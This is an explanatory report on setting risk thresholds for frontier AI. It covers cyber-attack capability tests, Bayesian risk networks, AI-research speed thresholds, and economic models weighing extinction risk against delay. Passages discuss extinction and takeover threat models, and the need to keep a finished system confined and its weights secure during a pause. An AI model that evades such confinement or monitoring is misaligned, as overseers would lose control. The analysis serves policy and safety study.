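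A bigger problem is that most of the estimated harm doesn't depend on the ability being tested. The main test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, but GPT-5.5's lower success rate reduces the estimated harm only to $55.9 billion. Even for a model that never completes the attack, the estimate is $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the limit. The calculation therefore can't be used to decide where on this test to set the threshold.

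Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at least sometimes. They chose this threshold because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It is a reasonable warning sign, and outsiders can test it, but it doesn't follow from an acceptable level of harm.

A shared rule would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, even though its Mythos Preview was more capable.

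The number of attempts also matters. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with their statistical method, one success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A regulator could make the rule much stricter just by ordering more attempts.

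For biological attacks, the method doesn't produce a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Researchers can divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of passing each one, but they have to rely on experts' guesses for those chances. Dividing an attack into stages still shows which AI abilities to watch. If a novice already had an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice on planning could raise the overall chance of success by at most a quarter. Help with laboratory work could matter much more, because far fewer novices would get through that stage without it.

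### How a Bayesian network handles uncertainty

Anterola and colleagues multiply single values, although many of their inputs could be wrong by a large factor. Their results include two estimates of how often an attack on a company network would succeed, 60% and 8.4%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Bayesian network, which keeps this kind of uncertainty in the calculation.

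A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing a message is, how skilled the attacker is and how well email filters work. Given new evidence about one variable, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others.

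In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages written by AI, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing messages, 300 of them written by AI, and filters stop 90% of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that half of experts think the filters stop 90% of the AI messages too, and half think they stop only 60%.

About 25 people will click if the optimists are right, and about 73 if the pessimists are right. The average of 49 would look safe under a limit of 50 clicks, even though there is a 50% chance that the true number is far above the limit.

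Suppose a test shows that three of ten AI messages get past the filters. This result is about 3.7 times as likely if the pessimists are right as if they are wrong, so the probability that they are right rises from 50% to 79%. The chance of exceeding the limit rises by the same amount. The company still has to decide what chance is high enough to act on, and the cost rule can help.

The network also shows which uncertainty matters most. In this example, raising the filters' catch rate for AI messages from 60% to 90% would prevent two-thirds of the clicks, so the company should probably spend its next testing budget on the filters.

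But a network can't make up for missing evidence. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts often disagree about AI threats, and that security companies may exaggerate the dangers their products protect against. Researchers would also have to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods, and they can't easily check whether it predicts catastrophes correctly because there have been so few. It works worst for the rare disasters that worry people most, and best for phishing and similar crimes, where new data arrive constantly.

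### Measuring the pace of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a rule that the companies have already more or less accepted, rather than using the harm formula. Such research could make almost every other danger worse, and nobody has past cases to estimate the damage from.

Anthropic's policy refers to AI progress doubling in speed over a year, and OpenAI's to progress becoming five times as fast for several months. If "several" means three, the two are equivalent, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed each produce one extra year of progress. Anterola and colleagues therefore set the threshold at progress five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

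Progress here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's models improved by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They improved by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the earlier pace, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold.

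The earlier trend has to stay fixed as the baseline. If the baseline rose with each year's faster progress, progress could keep accelerating without ever reaching five times the baseline rate.

This is a lax rule. A company would have to gain about 20 points in three months, more than Anthropic gained in the year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers would notice the gain only after the company already had a model that could speed up research further. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to.

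The rule also doesn't measure danger directly. Unsupervised progress at twice the normal speed could be more dangerous than supervised progress at five times the normal speed. The speed-up might also come from more chips instead of automated research, although Anterola and colleagues argue that unusually fast progress would justify precautions whatever caused it.

### What nuclear power and aviation tolerate

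Older industries do have numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight.

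The aviation limit looks far stricter because it is set per hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, it comes to a chance of about three in a million per year. The unit would matter even more for AI. If a service answered a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would allow one every day.

Nobody can check the aviation limit just by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur. They also learn from accidents and near misses. This evidence stays useful because most parts of an aircraft will behave much the same next year.

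AI developers have few past incidents to learn from and often don't know why a model fails. A new model may behave differently from the last one, and attackers change their methods once a safeguard stops them. The available information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about hostile groups. A company could calculate a figure to support a promise of one-in-a-billion risk, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the figure.

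Even good data wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow a one in a million chance of such an accident each year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times lower, although both countries have experienced engineers and good records.

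### The harm levels in laws and company policies

AI laws and company policies usually specify how large a harm has to be, but not how likely:

| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's 2025 framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

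By this measure, the state laws are much stricter than OpenAI's framework. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe in California but fall well below the level OpenAI's policy describes.

To know when to stop, a company needs a probability as well as a level of harm. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to $1 billion in damage, so a ban on any such chance would cover nearly all of them. The European Union's AI Act does mention probability, as Koessler and colleagues point out, but it only requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

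Turning a harm level into a risk threshold can also change its meaning. SB 53's $1 billion figure refers to one incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the average harm expected in a year. By their measure, 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each reach the limit, even though none of them is close to a catastrophe. A 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster stays below the limit, because its expected cost is $500 million. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. A legislature mainly worried about disasters should limit their probability separately from the total cost of ordinary crime.

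A number written into law isn't necessarily binding either. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all companies.

### How small permitted risks add up

Companies often judge marginal risk because they don't want to take the blame for crimes that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues agree that this usually makes sense for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. But they want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

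They also find it unclear whether a company should compare its new model with a world without AI, with its own earlier models or with its competitors' models. If companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each can justify taking a risk by predicting that the others will take it.

Small increases in risk can add up quickly. Suppose a rule lets companies release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If five companies each release four models a year, they could raise that chance by two percentage points in the first year and ten in five years without breaking the rule.

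Even if companies measure risk against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021, several of them could each stay within the same limit and together exceed it.

It can also be hard to say who caused the increase. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, and an attacker could have used either one. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its model, so by the usual legal test neither caused it, even though the two releases together made the attack possible.

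A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry. American rocket-launch rules have done something similar on a small scale. They used to limit the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast waves to 30 in a million each, and now they limit the three together to 100 in a million. If AI companies shared a limit, the first to release their models might use it up, and a later company with a safer model might have to wait. The regulator would need a way to divide the permitted risk among companies, and much better risk estimates than anyone has now.

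### Who should choose the number

Koessler and colleagues think companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds, but they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them. Setting a threshold means deciding how much to value a life, how to treat future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make these decisions whenever they release a model, usually without saying so.

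Experts can estimate how likely an attack is, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Jackson and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey on thresholds for advanced AI, call this a problem for society, not statistics. Most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks didn't choose the risk, and public opinion can take years to change a safety standard. A regulator could shorten that delay by consulting the public before setting a limit, as the American nuclear regulator has done.

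Regulators have no reliable method for choosing an acceptable level of harm. Most have copied the level used in other industries or countries. When maritime regulators tried to work out how much benefit would justify a death, they looked at aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that everyone can use.

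A national regulator would also be setting the acceptable level of risk for people in other countries. American nuclear rules cover the risk to people within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An attack carried out with an American model could hit a hospital anywhere in the world, and its patients would have had no say in how much risk the American regulator allowed.

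## Arguments for erring on the side of caution or of speed

If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%, neither the cost rule nor a risk threshold gives a usable answer. People then argue about which mistake is safer to make. Those who favour caution point out that some catastrophes are permanent, and those who favour speed reply that delay kills people too.

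### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known argument for caution is the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarizes it as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm, and to be cautious until someone shows that they are safe.

In its weak form, the precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious or irreversible threat before they are certain it is real. Hardly anyone objects, because governments are rarely certain when they act. But the principle doesn't specify how likely a threat must be before a regulator acts, or how much to spend on preventing it.

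According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong form of the precautionary principle also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 is an example. Answering a virologist's question might help an attacker, and refusing might delay a vaccine. Anthropic couldn't prove either was harmless, so the strong form would forbid both.

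In practice, people avoid the paralysis by applying the principle only to whatever is new. They can reach a decision because they count the risks of a new model but ignore those of the diseases it might help to cure.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle doesn't require zero risk or ignore trade-offs. On his reading, it requires companies to study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a much better rule, but a regulator who follows it still has to set a threshold for how much evidence of safety is enough.

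### Avoiding the worst case

Sunstein defends a narrower kind of precaution based on a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this can be reasonable if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, nobody can estimate its probability, and preventing it doesn't require giving up too much.

Those conditions matter because maximin ignores probability. Someone who used it every day would never cross a road.

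DNA screening fits the conditions well. The worst outcome without screening is an engineered epidemic, while the worst that most customers would face with it is a late order and a slightly higher price. But if screening became so expensive that small laboratories gave up vaccine research, its worst outcome could be catastrophic too.

The worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction, but the worst outcome of permanently banning it might also be extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that it could have stopped. If so, maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy, because it compares only their worst outcomes. Arguing that one of these disasters is much more likely means using probabilities, which maximin ignores.

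### What a delay buys

MIRI's comparison to a car near a cliff in fog relies on extinction being permanent, unlike a delay. That difference is a good reason to wait, provided people use the time to learn something or to make the system safer.

Suppose releasing a model would gain $10 billion if it is safe and lose $100 billion if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of $4.5 billion. A year of further study would cost $1 billion. If the study were certain to reveal any danger, waiting would have an expected value of $8.5 billion, because the developer would release the model only if it was safe. If the study couldn't reveal anything, waiting would have an expected value of $3.5 billion. Waiting has a higher expected value than releasing now if the study has more than a 20% chance of catching a dangerous model.

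Delay also causes permanent losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. About seven million people die in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's postponement, but only the deaths that the postponed model would have prevented count against the delay. If it would have prevented one in 1,000, the postponement would result in about 7,000 deaths.

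A delay may also be harder to end than expected. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Setting an end date, or a test that would end the delay, makes this less likely.

### Adopting a new technology gradually

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the value of waiting to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster.

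In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic, and after 20 such years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. If it does arrive, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

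The best policy is to let the sectors where the new technology could do the least damage adopt it first, and let the others follow as the fear of disaster fades. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the seemingly strange conclusion that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also means faster-growing damage. If most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few decades loses only a small part of them.

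The next table uses their formula to test this result by changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Years to full adoption at 2.6% growth | Years to full adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Their example | 43 | 59 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 36 | 32 |
| One sector in ten can't switch back, instead of half | 22 | 34 |

The discount rate is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. Raising it by one percentage point reverses the result that faster progress calls for more delay, and people should then finish adopting the faster technology first. The case for gradual adoption holds under both changes, but the result about faster progress is too sensitive to rely on.

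Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If a company counted damage worth five times its output as only about 2.2 times its output, full adoption at the slower growth rate would take about 30 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm. Barring it from certain sectors resembles a filter that blocks virology but allows accounting.

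Their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be better.

Suppose AI brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but has a one-in-three chance of also doing $400 billion of damage in each. Using it everywhere in the first period loses $33 billion on average, but people then know whether it is harmful. If they continue only when it isn't, they gain $67 billion on average in the second period, for an average net gain of $33 billion. If they couldn't stop using AI after finding the harm, they would lose an average of $67 billion over the two periods.

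Both models can be right about different dangers. A company may have to deploy its customer-service agent to learn that it gives bad refunds, and it can then switch the agent off. It shouldn't deploy an AI to learn whether it can design a pathogen, because testers can study that in a laboratory and nobody can undo the harm.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Neither of those models includes extinction. The economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

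In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a risk δ of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to use it. If they survive, they stop and keep their higher consumption forever. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Maximising expected wellbeing gives a simple rule, which is to keep using AI as long as

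v(c) < g / δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six in the United States today, because people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g / δ is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

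How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. With today's consumption, c, set at 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 now and could never exceed 7 as c grows.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
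|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A society with γ of 1 should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ falls to 5, which is below six, so people should never start at any γ in the table. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and no expert can reliably tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one.

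His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, in which people either adopt AI and face the whole risk of extinction immediately, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for four possible rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
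|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ of 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because it would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7 at most, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway. Halving the death rate makes far more difference because it raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

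Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10%. If γ (relative risk aversion) is 2 or 3, that risk is too high to accept for higher incomes alone, but acceptable if AI would also halve the death rate. People who disagree about whether to take the risk should therefore focus less on how rich AI would make them than on whether it would cure diseases, and whether a weaker, safer AI could cure them too.

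Jones notes two important omissions in his model. It leaves out the possibility of reducing the risk by waiting. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that could kill a patient who would otherwise die slowly. In his comparison, the patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime.

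He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it went well and cured ageing, they would have about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

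These are break-even points, not recommendations, because waiting might make the launch safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times if people value all future years equally:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
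| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a 50% risk down to 45% after one year. Waits are longest when safety work makes slow but useful progress, because waiting is pointless if the work achieves nothing, and people don't need to wait long if it achieves a lot.

A modest change to one input can switch the best choice from "launch now" to "never launch". In the table, the best choice is to launch now when the risk is 50% and there is no safety progress. But if people discount future years by 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to 44%, which is below the 50% risk, so they should never launch.

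The assumed death rate matters just as much. Bostrom's model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, so 2.5% die each year. But only 62 million people die each year, about 0.8% of the world's population, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold. With a death rate of 0.8%, a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

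Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives of 100 years each. Counting those lives would lower the break-even risk from 97% to about 1% if AI didn't lengthen them, but leave it at 97% if AI lengthened them as much as ours. Jones finds the same pattern. With γ of 2 and infinite consumption as the reward, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce the death rate, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate.

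In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI quickly. He calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, so he isn't simply putting future generations ahead of himself.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, a late pause is best, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and once it exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. If the risk is 50% today, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years after the system exists before launching it.

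This would mean lax limits on training and a very strict standard for release. It works only if the developer can keep the finished system confined and its weights secure during the pause. Christiano's worry about theft is therefore a reason to pause earlier.

### Tiny chances of unlimited loss

Counting future generations can make the potential loss so large that a rule based on expected losses would block even a homework question, just as an infinite loss would block any request that carried any risk at all. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and nobody can prove that answering the homework question carries a smaller risk than that.

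One reply is that blocking the question also carries a remote risk, since an answer might lead the student to prevent a pandemic one day. If nobody has reason to think one of these remote possibilities is more likely than the other, they cancel out, and the decision should depend on ordinary harms and benefits.

In Jones's model, unlimited stakes can support opposite conclusions. If people don't discount the future at all and AI doesn't reduce the death rate, no risk of extinction is worth taking, even for infinite wealth. But if γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds the second result unappealing, which is one reason to prefer a model in which wellbeing has a ceiling.

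People could cap the size of the loss, but the threshold would then depend on the cap they chose. They could also ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, as most people do in daily life. But a service that answers a billion requests a day would have to apply that limit to the total risk from all its requests.

A more practical test is whether anyone can describe how a particular action would lead to disaster. Experts can describe this for instructions on making a virus more transmissible, but not for a homework question about giraffes. The test will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so it is better suited to filters than to decisions about much more capable models.

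None of these replies refutes someone who puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 10%. That probability isn't tiny, and it would justify large sacrifices for safety even if we counted only people alive today.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a model is dangerous range from 2% to 30%. On that same evidence, the developer can release the model if a regulator must show that it is more likely dangerous than safe, but not if the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%.

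The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the money for more tests. A developer that can proceed unless somebody else finds a danger has little reason to look for one. It also bears only part of the risk, like the companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

But the standard has to be one that a safe model can meet. A 2023 open letter, quoted by Gans, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, to allow time to develop safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As with safety cases, such a requirement amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to provide the proof. Even the prospect of a heavier burden can reduce innovation. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

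It makes sense to assign the burden of proof according to whether a release can be undone. A developer should have to show that publishing a model's weights is safe before doing so, because it can never take them back. A hosted service can still be restricted later, so a regulator that wants to shut one down should have to give evidence of danger, unless the service could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

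A regulator that wants to extend a delay, such as Amodei's waiting period, should also have to explain what people will learn from the extra time.

### When a rival won't wait

All these arguments change if a rival can overtake a developer that waits. Amodei wants to slow AI down but not stop it, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now and a 2% chance if it waits a year. A careless rival's system has a 20% chance. Whoever launches first determines the outcome, and r is the chance that the rival gets there first during the delay. The total risk of waiting is then

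2% × (1 − r) + 20% × r.

This is less than 5% as long as r is below one in six. Rivalry therefore justifies launching early only if the delay is fairly likely to give the rival the lead. If the rival's risk were 8% instead of 20%, waiting would be safer as long as r was below one half. If the rival's risk stayed at 20% but a year of safety work reduced the careful developer's risk only to 4%, r would have to be below about 6% for waiting to be safer.

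The calculation is easy to abuse because every developer can see itself as the careful one. Suppose two developers each face the risks above, 5% if they launch now and 2% if they wait, but each believes the other's risk is 20%. Both may launch now, although they could have reduced the risk to 2% by waiting together. Better information about each other's safety work would help them as much as a stricter rule would.

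Some rivals may also want to take larger risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Sharing safety techniques can backfire as a result. Someone who accepts risks of up to 10% won't launch a system with a 15% risk, but will launch it once a shared technique reduces the risk to 9%.

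Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might work in secret, or move to countries with weaker rules. An exemption for national security might shift research from companies to armies. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ends. But he thinks that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

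Competition is a stronger reason for loosening some safeguards than others. A limit on training that binds only one country may let another take the lead. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen barely slows the developer's research, so competition is a weak reason to remove it. Monitoring slows research more, because it uses computing power that could have trained models. Strong protection of the model weights may also slow research, but a developer loses its lead if a rival steals its best model.
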